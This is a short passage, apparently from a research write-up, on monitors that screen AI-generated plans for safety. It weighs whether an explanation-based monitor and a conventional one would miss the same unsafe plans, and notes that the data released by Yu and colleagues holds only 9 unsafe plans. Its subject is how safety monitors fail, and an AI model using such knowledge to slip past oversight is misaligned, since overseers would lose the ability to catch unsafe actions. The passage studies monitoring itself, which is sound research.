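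An explanation-based monitor and a conventional one differ more in the evidence they use than these two scores do, so the monitors' errors may coincide less often. That is only a guess until someone counts the overlap. Yu and colleagues have released their plans and the results of each run, so the count could be fairly easy, but 9 unsafe plans would be too few to settle the question.
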